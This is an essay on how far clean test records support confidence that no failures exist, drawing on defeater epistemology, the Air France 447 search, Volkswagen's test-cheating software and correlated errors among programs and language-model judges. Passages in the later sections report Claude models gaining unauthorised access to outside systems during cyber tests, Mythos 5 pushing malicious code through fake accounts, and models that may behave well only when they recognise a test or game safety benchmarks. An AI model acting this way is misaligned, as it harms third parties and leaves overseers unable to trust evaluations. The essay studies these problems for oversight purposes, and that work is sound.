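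Standards are hard to evaluate for a similar reason. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, point out that nobody expects to find faults in finished safety-critical software or to see it fail in use, so researchers can't judge a standard by counting the faults or failures it prevents. They proposed an experiment to test whether meeting a standard justifies confidence that a program has no faults, and whether that confidence leads to sound predictions of failure-free operation.

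Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that even a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification doesn't settle whether the program can fail. The proof may contain a mistake, and the formal description it relies on may not match the real program and its surroundings. They thought better techniques could greatly reduce the first problem but not the second. An assessor could still use a proof as evidence by estimating how often such proofs are wrong. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011, the tools had improved, but they complained that nobody was recording how often proofs were wrong.

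## Reasons to stop trusting a clean record

A month after the hospital starts using its dosing program, a nurse might report that it returned ten times the right dose for a patient. That would show that the program has a failure. Or the pharmacist might discover that the comparison tool marks every pair of doses as a match. That wouldn't show that the program has a failure, but it would remove the hospital's reason for thinking that there were none.

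### Pollock's red light

In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes these two kinds of news as rebutting and undercutting defeaters. When P is a good but inconclusive reason for believing Q, a rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q, and an undercutting defeater is a reason for doubting that P would be true only if Q were. His example of an undercutting defeater involves an object that looks red. Someone who learns that red lights are shining on it, and that such lights can make other things look red, can no longer conclude from its appearance that it is red. But the lights are no reason to think that it isn't red, because red objects look red in red light too.

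Suppose the hospital began with a 50% probability that its program had no failures, and thought its tests had a 90% chance of detecting any that existed. The clean record raised the probability of no failures to about 91%. The nurse's report, once confirmed, lowers it to zero. The discovery about the tool only returns it to 50%, because the record is no longer evidence either way. The hospital would be wrong to conclude from that discovery that the program probably has failures, or to stay at 91% because nobody has yet seen a wrong dose.

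One wrong dose refutes the claim that no failure exists, but it may not refute the claim about the failure rate. The discovery about the tool removes the support for every claim the hospital drew from the record.

A single piece of news can be both kinds of defeater, as McGrath (2021) notes in *Undercutting Defeat*. If the nurse's patient was one of the 1,000 whose doses the pharmacist had checked, the report shows both that the program fails and that the pharmacist missed the failure.

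### A dead detector and a coarse net

A broken detector can go unnoticed for a long time, because a working detector also raises no alarms when there are no failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on one of the AI company's published assessments of catastrophic risks from its models, says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content, and revised its view of one kind of chemical and biological risk for the worse. The absence of alarms during those months was no evidence about anything the gap let through.

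A detector can also work as designed but be unable to detect the cases in question. In *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), the astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who studies sea life with a net of two-inch mesh. The scientist concludes from the catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. Every further haul fits both conclusions. An onlooker objects that the net can't catch anything smaller, and the scientist replies that whatever the net can't catch is outside the subject.

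Anyone who measures the mesh has an undercutting defeater for the conclusion about size, even if they have never seen a small creature. The measurement weakens the conclusion about gills less, because that conclusion may still hold for creatures over two inches. Similarly, if the hospital's comparison tool rounds both doses to the nearest milligram before comparing them, it can't detect an error of a tenth of a milligram. The record would still be good evidence about adults taking 500 milligrams, but poor evidence about newborns taking less than one milligram.

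Sometimes searchers leave out part of what they meant to search. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August, staff came across these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

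### Things that behave differently when tested

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have exposed the problem, because these cars would have passed every time, just as clean cars would. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road.

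AI models can sometimes recognise a test, for example because the situation looks artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It weakens a clean record if a model that would otherwise misbehave behaves well when it recognises a test. If such a model recognises a fraction r of tests, a test's detection probability falls from a to a(1 − r). Passing a test with a detection probability of 0.9 normally favours "no failure" by a factor of 10. If the model recognises half of all tests, the factor is 1.8, and if it recognises nine in ten, the factor is 1.1.

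More tests help if the model recognises some and misses others at random. Ten tests that it recognises half the time have a combined detection probability of 99.7%. But if it recognises either all of the tests or none of them, with equal probability, adding similar tests can't raise the combined probability above 50%.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's developer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. The two organizations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models were aware of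 being evaluated.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reported that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. The newer models could be less inclined to attack, or they could be holding back because they recognise the test, and the results fit both explanations. Knowing how often they attack in runs where they don't mention a test would help, but it would not settle the matter, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

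### Tests seen in advance and results held back

Suppose the program's supplier gets the pharmacist's 1,000 prescriptions before the check and adds a line of code for each one that returns the right answer. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, the program then does as well on those cases in real use as it does under test. The clean record still supports the claim about the tested cases, but it gives almost no evidence about the failure rate, because those cases are no longer a sample of the prescriptions the program will handle.

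People can produce the same effect without meaning to cheat. An engineer who repairs each wrong dose and reruns the same cases will eventually get a clean record, whether the repairs fixed the underlying formula or only those cases. AI companies report scores on standard tests of whether their models behave as intended, but in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game these tests. The hospital can remove this doubt by using fresh cases drawn after the last change to the program. Fresh cases help less with an AI model, because it may have learned to do well on a general type of test, including new tests of that type.

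A record can also look clean because someone withheld the rest of it. Suppose a program gets 1% of doses wrong. It has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests, so one clean set favours "no failures" over "1% wrong" by a factor of about 20. If the supplier runs 20 such sets and shows the hospital only a clean one, the program has a 63% chance of producing at least one clean set, and the factor falls to about 1.6, even though the 300 results are genuine and the detector worked. The hospital would need to know how many other sets the supplier ran.

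### The search for Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France airliner disappeared over the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people aboard. Its last reported position and the time of its last message implied that it had come down within 40 nautical miles of that position. Both flight recorders carried a beacon that should have sounded under water for about 40 days. Two ships towing listening equipment searched along the intended flight path for 31 days and detected no signal. Searchers then scanned parts of the seabed with sonar in 2009 and 2010 and found no wreck.

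In July 2010 French accident investigators asked a group of analysts where to look next for the wreck of Air France Flight 447. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes their method. They began with a probability map made from 75,000 points, each a possible location of the wreck. For each unsuccessful search, they multiplied each point's weight by the probability that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to one. This shifted weight from the points that a good search had covered to all the others.

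The effect of the beacons' silence depended on how likely the ships were to hear a working beacon. The analysts calculated that the equipment had at least a 0.9 probability of detecting one within 1,730 metres. They used 0.9, the lower bound, because manufacturers' and operators' estimates had tended to be optimistic in past searches. Data from earlier crashes suggested that a beacon had a 0.8 probability of surviving.

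If the two beacons survive or fail independently, both survive with probability 0.64, and the chance of hearing at least one is then 0.99. Exactly one survives with probability 0.32, and the chance of hearing it is 0.9. The combined detection probability is

0.64 × 0.99 + 0.32 × 0.9 = 0.92

But the recorders may have been close together, so that a crash violent enough to destroy one beacon would also destroy the other. Treating the pair as a single beacon gives a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 chance of detection. Stone and colleagues counted this case three times as heavily as the independent one, for a weighted average of 0.77. A point within range of a ship's path therefore kept 23% of its weight.

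The resulting map allowed for failed beacons, but the analysts doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed neither had worked. The 2011 search began near the centre of the circle and found the wreck within a week, about 14,000 feet down. It lay in a high-probability area of the second map, where ships had already listened thoroughly for the beacons. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it made no sound. The statistician Welsh (2014), in *Discussion*, points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled the area out because ships had already covered it.

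Stone and colleagues later said that instead of drawing two maps to handle their doubts, they should have calculated a joint distribution, meaning a probability for every combination of wreck location and beacon condition. Stone, the lead analyst, added in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (Stone, 2014) that this would have given the investigators a probability that the beacons had failed.

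A simplified example shows what they would have gained. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the wreck lies in the zone the ships covered, and a 20% chance that both beacons are dead. If the wreck is in the zone and at least one beacon works, the ships have a 90% chance of hearing a signal. After they hear nothing, the probability that the wreck is in the zone falls from 50% to 22%, and the probability that both beacons are dead rises from 20% to 31%. Now suppose that a sonar search everywhere else, with a 90% chance of detecting the wreck if it is there, finds nothing. The probability that the wreck is in the zone rises to 74%, and the probability that both beacons are dead rises to 58%, even though nobody has examined a beacon.

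A joint distribution also prevents an error when a ship passes the same point repeatedly. Stone and colleagues multiplied a point's weight by 0.23 for each path that came within range, so two paths would leave it with about 5% of its original weight. But if both beacons were dead, a second pass would add no information. By their own figures, the probability that both were dead was 0.16, so no number of passes should have reduced a point's weight below 16% of its original value.

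### A ceiling on what repetition can prove

The same limit applies to any search whose detector might not work. Suppose the detector works with probability w. If it works, each search has a probability a of finding a failure that exists. If it doesn't, no search finds anything. The probability that n searches all miss an existing failure is

(1 − w) + w(1 − a)^n

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first doesn't change. If there are no false alarms, the likelihood ratio favouring "none" is one divided by this sum, so it cannot exceed 1/(1 − w). In the example of the pharmacist who would either certainly find the failure or never find it, w was one half, so a hundred repeats left the factor at 2.

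The table assumes even odds at the start, a w of 0.8 and an a of 0.5.

| Clean searches | Factor favouring "none" | Probability of "none" | Probability that the detector is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 4.98 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| No limit | 5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

If we knew the detector worked, ten clean searches would favor "none" by a factor of 1,024. Here the factor levels off at 5 and belief in "none" at 0.83. The probability that the detector is broken rises from 0.2 to 0.33, because a broken detector always gives a clean result and a working one only sometimes does. A long clean record is therefore evidence both that there are no failures and that the search can't detect failures.

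After ten clean searches, another ten would raise the probability that no failures remain by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Confirming that the detector had been working would raise it to 99.9%. The easiest way to check is often a positive control, such as a prescription with a deliberately wrong dose.

There is a ceiling on how strongly repeated clean searches can support the conclusion that no failures remain, because a broken detector stays broken from one search to the next. If each search had an independent 20% chance of a breakdown, ten clean searches would favour that conclusion by a factor of about 165. The same ceiling applies when a second searcher borrows the first one's detector.

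Stone and colleagues used this formula for the first stage of the search for the crashed Air France plane. Aircraft and ships had looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any. The analysts thought such a delay so unlikely that they gave a probability of 0.7 to the search having been ineffective for some unknown reason. If q is the probability that an effective search would have missed debris from a given point, they put the actual probability of missing it at 0.7 + 0.3q. The six days of searching could therefore lower the odds of any location by a factor of at most about 1.4.

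High confidence in a search's result requires at least as much confidence in the search itself. If a hospital starts at even odds that no failures remain and wants to reach 1,000 to 1 by searching, it has to be at least 99.9% sure beforehand that its search works.

### When a doubt counts

Under Pollock's definition, defeating a clean record requires a reason to believe that the connection fails. The bare possibility that the detector was off is not enough. Every detector might have been off, so no clean record would ever support anything if that possibility could defeat it. The formula for repeated searches already includes this possibility in w. If the hospital is 99.9% sure that its comparison tool works, a remark at a meeting that the tool might have been off adds no new information. But a log showing that the latest update disabled half the copies of the tool might lower w to 0.5, which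 would reduce the ceiling from 1,000 to 2.

Many doubts fall between a remark and a log in strength. Pollock at first held that a defeater too weak to defeat an inference had no effect on it, but by 2001 he thought it could still reduce the support for the conclusion. He also came to accept that several defeaters can together defeat an argument that none of them could defeat alone. Both changes fit the arithmetic. If a search depends on ten separate things going right, each with a probability of 95%, then w is about 0.6 and the ceiling is 2.5, even though no one of the ten doubts would be reason enough to abandon the search.

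A defeater may count even before anyone learns of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* separates facts that defeat knowledge from mental states that defeat justification. In a well-known example by Alvin Goldman, Henry drives through a town full of fake barns and happens to look at one of the few real ones. His belief that it is a barn is true and reasonable, but most philosophers would say that he doesn't know it, because with so many fakes around, which he is unaware of, he is right only by luck. If he learned about the fakes, his belief would no longer be reasonable either.

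Likewise, a hospital whose tool was off doesn't know that its program is sound, even if it is. Its confidence may still be reasonable until someone tells it about the tool. Some philosophers add that evidence people don't have can count against them if they could easily get it or had a duty to look for it. They have in mind cases like one of Gilbert Harman's, in which a person hasn't opened letters that would change their mind. A hospital that has left the toolmaker's warning unopened for a month has less excuse than one that received no warning.

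### Sturgeon's milk taster

In *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, Scott Sturgeon argues that Pollock misunderstood how undercutting works. He describes someone who checks milk by taking a sip. Like most people, the taster relies largely on smell but believes that only taste is involved. Someone trustworthy then says that the taster is having random hallucinations of smell. On Pollock's account, this report is an undercutter because it gives a reason to doubt that the experience would have occurred only if the milk was fresh. But the taster thinks smell played no part, and so seems quite reasonable to keep believing that the milk is fresh.

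Sturgeon concludes that an undercutting defeater works only if the person also has a belief about what the challenged belief is based on. He supports this with an unpublished thought experiment by Dorothy Edgington. Before looking at a house, a burglar plans and expects to break in only if it has no alarm. After seeing what looks like an alarm, the burglar expects to stay away whether or not it is real, because the decision now depends on what the burglar saw. Sturgeon takes this to show that when people learn something by looking, they also register that they learned it by looking. A rebutting defeater does not require a belief about the basis of the challenged belief, so he thinks the two kinds of defeater work in fundamentally different ways.

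Casullo (2016), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects all of this. As McGrath presents the argument, Casullo imagines someone with equally strong evidence for and against a claim. Either the person has to believe that the two sides are equally strong before one can defeat the other, or the balance of evidence is enough. If it is enough for rebutting, Casullo sees no reason to require more for undercutting.

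McGrath partly agrees with Sturgeon. In a version of the milk case where the taster relies on smell alone, McGrath accepts that the hallucination report leaves the belief justified, because the taster forms it directly from an experience, without reasoning from a premise. A defeater here has to give the taster a reason to think that the belief has an unreliable source, which McGrath calls higher-order defeat and treats as a third kind of defeat. But McGrath thinks Pollock was right about inference. In one of Sturgeon's examples, a pollster finds that 87% of 1,000 Texans say they will vote Republican, infers that roughly 87% of Texans will, and then learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping coins. The pollster can't reasonably keep drawing that inference, even if the pollster has come to think that the belief rests on something else.

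People who rely on clean records are like the pollster, since they infer from a record that a program is sound. Suppose a hospital manager trusts the program because of the comparison tool's report, but misremembers and credits the pharmacist's hand calculations. The manager hears that the tool was off and sees no reason to worry. Sturgeon's view implies that this news does not undercut the manager's trust, while McGrath's implies that it does. McGrath's view is better for patients, because the report no longer supports trusting the program, whatever the manager remembers. Sturgeon's example does help explain how an organisation can hear that a test was faulty and change nothing, if nobody remembers which conclusions depended on that test.

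### Whether undercutting makes sense at all

Demircioglu (2021), in *On the Very Idea of Undercutting Defeat*, doubts that the notion is coherent. An undercutter is supposed to destroy the support that some evidence gives to a claim, but if it has done so, there is no support left to defeat. Demircioglu rejects the reply that the evidence supported the claim until the undercutter arrived, because people sometimes learn of the evidence and the undercutter at the same moment. The tool's report also doesn't change when the undercutter arrives, and whether one thing supports another shouldn't depend on who has heard what. If the undercutter only indicates that the evidence gives no support, when in fact it does, then the undercutter is misleading, and Demircioglu thinks the total evidence still supports the claim.

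Probabilities can resolve this problem because they make support depend on what else one takes as given. In the table, a long clean record raises the probability of "none" from 0.5 to 0.83. If one also knows that the detector was broken, the same record leaves the probability at 0.5. Both statements are always true for everyone, so no support is destroyed. Someone who learns that the detector was broken stops relying on the first statement and relies on the second. The information about the detector also fits Pollock's description of an undercutter, since on its own it has no bearing on whether there are failures. Demircioglu has shown that "destroying support" is a poor metaphor, but this doesn't show that undercutting never happens.

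### When a defeater is itself defeated

A defeater can itself be defeated. Under the basic rule in Pollock (1994), *Justification and Defeat*, a conclusion stands if its premises stand and all its defeaters are defeated. In a standard example, you see Tom Grabit steal a library book. His mother says that he was abroad that day and that his identical twin was at the library. Her testimony would undermine your belief that Tom was the thief. If you then learn that she is a compulsive liar and that there is no twin, you are entitled to your original belief again.

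During the Air France search, the 2009 sonar search detected objects as small as oil drums on the ocean floor, which showed that the sonar worked at such depths. Stone and colleagues could then treat finding no wreck as strong evidence that it was not in the area the sonar had covered. The beacon search had no equivalent check. Even if the ships had lowered a working beacon and heard it, this would have shown only that the listening equipment worked, but the broken part was on the wreck.

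Anthropic ran a much larger scan to address doubts about its earlier, incomplete one. It searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is good evidence that the scan could detect such incidents, though a scan with only a 50% chance of detecting each one would still find all four one time in 16.

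Sometimes two sources undercut each other. In one of Pollock's examples, Jones says that Smith is untrustworthy, and Smith says the same of Jones. Pollock thinks we should accept neither claim if we have no other reason to prefer one. Similarly, if a hospital's two monitoring programs each report that the other is faulty, the hospital should trust neither until it has independently checked at least one.

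People can also try to undercut a failure that a test has found. In the four incidents, the test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the real internet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a critic's complaint that Anthropic told the US Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from this. That explanation would undercut the attacks as evidence of bad aims, because a well-behaved model that believed its targets were simulated might also have attacked them.

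The UK AI Security Institute's investigation weakens that defence for one test, in which Mythos 5 attacked a software project. When the institute replayed the test, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. The four earlier incidents involved different circumstances, and at least one involved a different model, so the result doesn't settle what would have happened in them.

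### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, published a review of the section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The review was almost entirely about undercutting. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in its previous report to "low".

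The case for "low" rested partly on the claim that the models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that was present in most situations but unknown to Anthropic. Anthropic based this claim on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, its view that its actual training was somewhat unlikely to have caused such misalignment, and its assessment of the models' behaviour. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only to the extent that the tests of those models would have exposed hidden misalignment. One limitation Anthropic listed is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

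Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If Anthropic would probably have written much the same report about a more dangerous model, the likelihood ratio is low and the report is weak evidence that this model is safe. They had no evidence that the model was more dangerous than Anthropic reported.

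METR had made similar complaints before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of using AI to automate AI research. In a separate review of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, but called several of the supporting claims weak. A record from real use is less likely to reflect a model behaving well because it was being tested. But a few weeks is a short time in which to observe a rare event, and the record includes only the incidents that somebody noticed.

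Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove any part of it, so readers had to consider whether someone had filtered it too. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during the process, which is easy to believe given the criticism that remains. But Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of the risk report, and those examples led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

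Even so, the reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. Pollock's theory allows for this because it treats two arguments for one conclusion separately, so defeating one doesn't defeat the other. An argument from limited capabilities doesn't depend on whether tests can detect a model's hidden aims, though it does depend on whether the model could hide some of its abilities. It also gets weaker as models become more capable, and Anthropic would then have to rely more on the methods the reviewers doubted.

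## Whether similar searchers miss the same failures

People who doubt a search often ask someone else to repeat it. Suppose the hospital's pharmacist has searched the dosing program for wrong doses and found none, so the hospital asks a second pharmacist to search it. The second search adds a lot if the two think of different cases, but if they took the same courses and read the same warnings, the second pharmacist will probably miss much of what the first overlooked.

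### Detectability

Each possible failure x has a detectability t(x), the chance that a searcher of a given kind would find it. For pharmacists, t might be 0.95 for a tenfold overdose in newborns and 0.01 for an error that needs an unusual pair of medicines. If the two pharmacists work separately, so that whether one finds a particular failure doesn't change the other's chance of finding it, they both miss x with probability (1 − t(x))^2.

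The hospital doesn't know which failure its program has, if any, so it has to average over the possible failures, weighted by how likely each one is. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, which measures how much it varies. Therefore

P(both miss) = (1 − mean t)^2 + variance of t

Unless every failure is equally easy to find, two similar searchers will both miss the same failure more often than we would expect from multiplying their separate miss rates, even if they never speak to each other. If one pharmacist misses a failure, it is probably hard to find, so a second pharmacist is likely to miss it too.

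If t is the chance that a searcher finds a given failure, the chance that all n searchers miss is the average of (1 − t)^n across failures. As n grows, (1 − t)^n shrinks to zero for every failure with some chance of detection, but stays at 1 for failures with t = 0. Adding searchers therefore moves the chance that all of them miss toward, but not below, the share of failures that none of them can find.

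Suppose each pharmacist finds 80% of failures on average. The table compares two ways this could come about.

| Pharmacists | Chance that all miss, if every failure is equally easy to find | Chance that all miss, if one failure in ten is invisible and the rest are equally easy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

If one failure in ten is invisible to every searcher, clean searches can favour "no failure" over "one failure" by a factor of at most 10, however many searches there are. A failure that is only hard to see can also escape. If each pharmacist has a 1% chance of noticing it, a hundred pharmacists will all miss it 37% of the time.

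Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed this kind of model at NASA for a related problem, whether separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Their model replaces detectability with difficulty, the chance that a program will fail on a given input. A flight-control program, for example, is more likely to fail when landing in turbulent wind than in level flight on a calm day. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a small invented example in which a program fails on 58 inputs in 10,000. Two such programs fail together on 37 inputs in 10,000 because the inputs differ so much in difficulty. Multiplying their failure rates would give only about 1 in 30,000.

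### Searchers of different kinds

The hospital could instead pair its pharmacist with a programmer who reads the code. Let t_A and t_B be the detectabilities for the two kinds of searcher. Then

P(both miss) = (1 − mean t_A)(1 − mean t_B) + covariance of t_A and t_B

The covariance is positive if failures that are easy for one kind of searcher to find tend to be easy for the other. It is negative if each kind tends to find what the other misses, and then the pair does better than two independent searchers would. In the extreme case, the pharmacist finds half of all failures and the programmer finds the other half, so together they miss none. Independent searchers with the same success rates would miss a quarter of the failures.

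Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller introduced the covariance term in 1989, again for separately written programs. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied it to searching a single program and tried it on data from an earlier experiment. The experimenters had planted eight faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. They trained some students to find faults by reading the code and others by running tests. From the results of 27 code checkers and 36 testers, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what share of the faults various pairs of them would miss.

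| Pair | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

For Program 2, the mixed pair did better than independence predicts. Nearly all the testers (94%) missed one fault that only 15% of the checkers missed, while 81% of the checkers missed another that 28% of the testers missed. Part of the difference came from the labels that specify which way trains may run over each section of track. Checkers missed 70% of the faults involving these labels, and testers missed 29%. Checkers did better on the other faults, missing 33% against the testers' 55%.

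In Program 1 the covariance was slightly positive, yet the mixed pair beat both of the others. There is a general reason to expect mixing to help. If the two kinds of searcher miss a given failure with probabilities a and b, then (a − b)^2 can't be negative, so ab is at most the average of a^2 and b^2. Averaged over all failures, a mixed pair never misses more than the average of the two same-kind pairs. It can still miss more than the better of those two. For example, if testers find everything that checkers find and much more, the hospital would do better with two testers than with one of each.

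The railway experiment can't show how much a mixed pair misses in practice. The experimenters planted only faults that either method could in principle detect, so they excluded any failure invisible to both kinds of searcher.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Another way to search for failures is to compare the answers of separately written programs. If two programs give different answers, at least one is wrong, but if both give the same wrong answer, the comparison misses the failure. Majority voting among such programs has the same weakness, so it depends on separate programmers making unrelated mistakes.

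Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran all 27 on a million inputs chosen to resemble real use. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the researchers rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

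Every group of programs whose failures were correlated included work from both universities, even though they are about 3,000 miles apart. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, and that participant's program tended to fail along with one by a Virginia student who had none. Often the faults looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but they caused failures on the same inputs.

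Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the voting method, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had used "classroom programmers" and a casual process. They said the task was too small to allow much diversity and that 200 acceptance tests per program were too few. In their own experiment at UCLA, they had removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance and found only one identical pair.

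Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA group had counted similar faults, when the question was whether the programs failed together. They found no evidence that the group had tested for independence. The acceptance tests, they said, only checked that the programs were fit for the experiment, since the students had already tested their own work. A NASA team that included one of the critics later studied 20 other programs and also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson thought that students, being less experienced, might well make more varied mistakes than professionals.

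The reply succeeds because the researchers had concluded only that failures were not independent for this problem. That is enough to refute the idea that working separately guarantees independent failures. The researchers had not measured how strongly failures would be correlated in a large industrial project.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, suggests that the missile task may have been close to a worst case. Its specification combines many conditions with "or". If one condition is true, the combined answer is true whatever the others are, which masks any mistakes in them. A mistake shows up only when all the other conditions are false, and this happens on the same inputs for every program. Two programs with unrelated internal mistakes can therefore fail together 10 or even 100 times as often as independence predicts. But masking can't be the whole explanation, because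 the NASA programs had little of it and still failed together often enough that a vote among three was on average only four times as reliable as a single program.

Bishop also describes a later flight-control experiment that partly supports the critics' point about process. It used stricter communication rules and much more thorough testing, and no fault appeared in more than two of the 12 programs. Better methods can reduce shared mistakes, but nobody can assume that none remain.

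Voting was still useful for the missile programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that, on average, a majority vote among three of them failed about one nineteenth as often as a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about one twenty-fifth as often as it did. In the NASA data, the improvement ranged from 2-fold to 64-fold depending on the operating conditions. A second opinion from a similar source usually has some value, but how much is hard to predict without measuring how often the two sources err together.

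### Language models that make the same mistakes

Researchers often use one language model to judge another's answers. If both models produce the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct and misses the failure.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes, using the answers 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when the accurate models came from different companies and had different designs.

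Random picking is a low standard of comparison because a well-written question has one especially tempting wrong answer, which independent people also choose. When one model judges another, though, the cause of their shared mistakes doesn't matter. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company. Better models may not check one another more effectively, because a more accurate judge makes fewer mistakes, but those it still makes are more likely to match the mistakes of another accurate model.

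Correlated errors in forecasting are harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models, for the probability that each of 568 events would happen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that they behave like a single forecaster with some noise. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters ignore the questions and independently pick random numbers between 40% and 60%. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.99, even though their forecasts are unrelated. So the 0.77 may partly reflect how uninformative the models' forecasts were.

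Even a sound measure of how often two models err together doesn't determine how often a whole group does. For example, if three searchers each miss half of all failures, and any two of them both miss a quarter, every pair looks independent. With these same rates, the group could find every failure, if each one escapes either exactly two searchers or none, or miss a quarter of them, if each one escapes either exactly one searcher or all three.

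*When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.11%, which is less than one question. A few mistakes in the answer key would noticeably change a count as small as 16, but the observed rate is about 30 times the predicted one. On a set of 200 harder questions, it was six times the predicted rate.

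The researchers in these studies could see shared errors because they had an answer key. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. In their proof, each score is the true quality of an answer plus that judge's error. If the true quality were ten points lower and every judge's error ten points higher, the scores and the disagreements among the judges would stay the same. Averaging the scores of more judges reduces the errors that differ between them but not the error they share.

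If five pharmacists check a hospital's program and find no failures, the hospital can't tell from their reports whether the program is sound or all five missed the same failures. It needs outside information, such as whether the pharmacists catch a planted failure or whether a patient has received a wrong dose. A planted failure helps only if it is a kind the pharmacists might miss, so they may be the wrong people to choose it.

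To predict which models fail differently, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. For each pair of models, they measured how much a compression program could shorten their answers when it processed them together, which indicates how much structure the texts share. They then removed the part of this measure that length and the mix of characters could explain. Pairs with less shared structure gave the same wrong answers less often on all ten sets of test questions, with an average correlation of −0.22 between structural difference and shared errors. Differences in what the answers meant didn't predict fewer shared errors after they accounted for structure.

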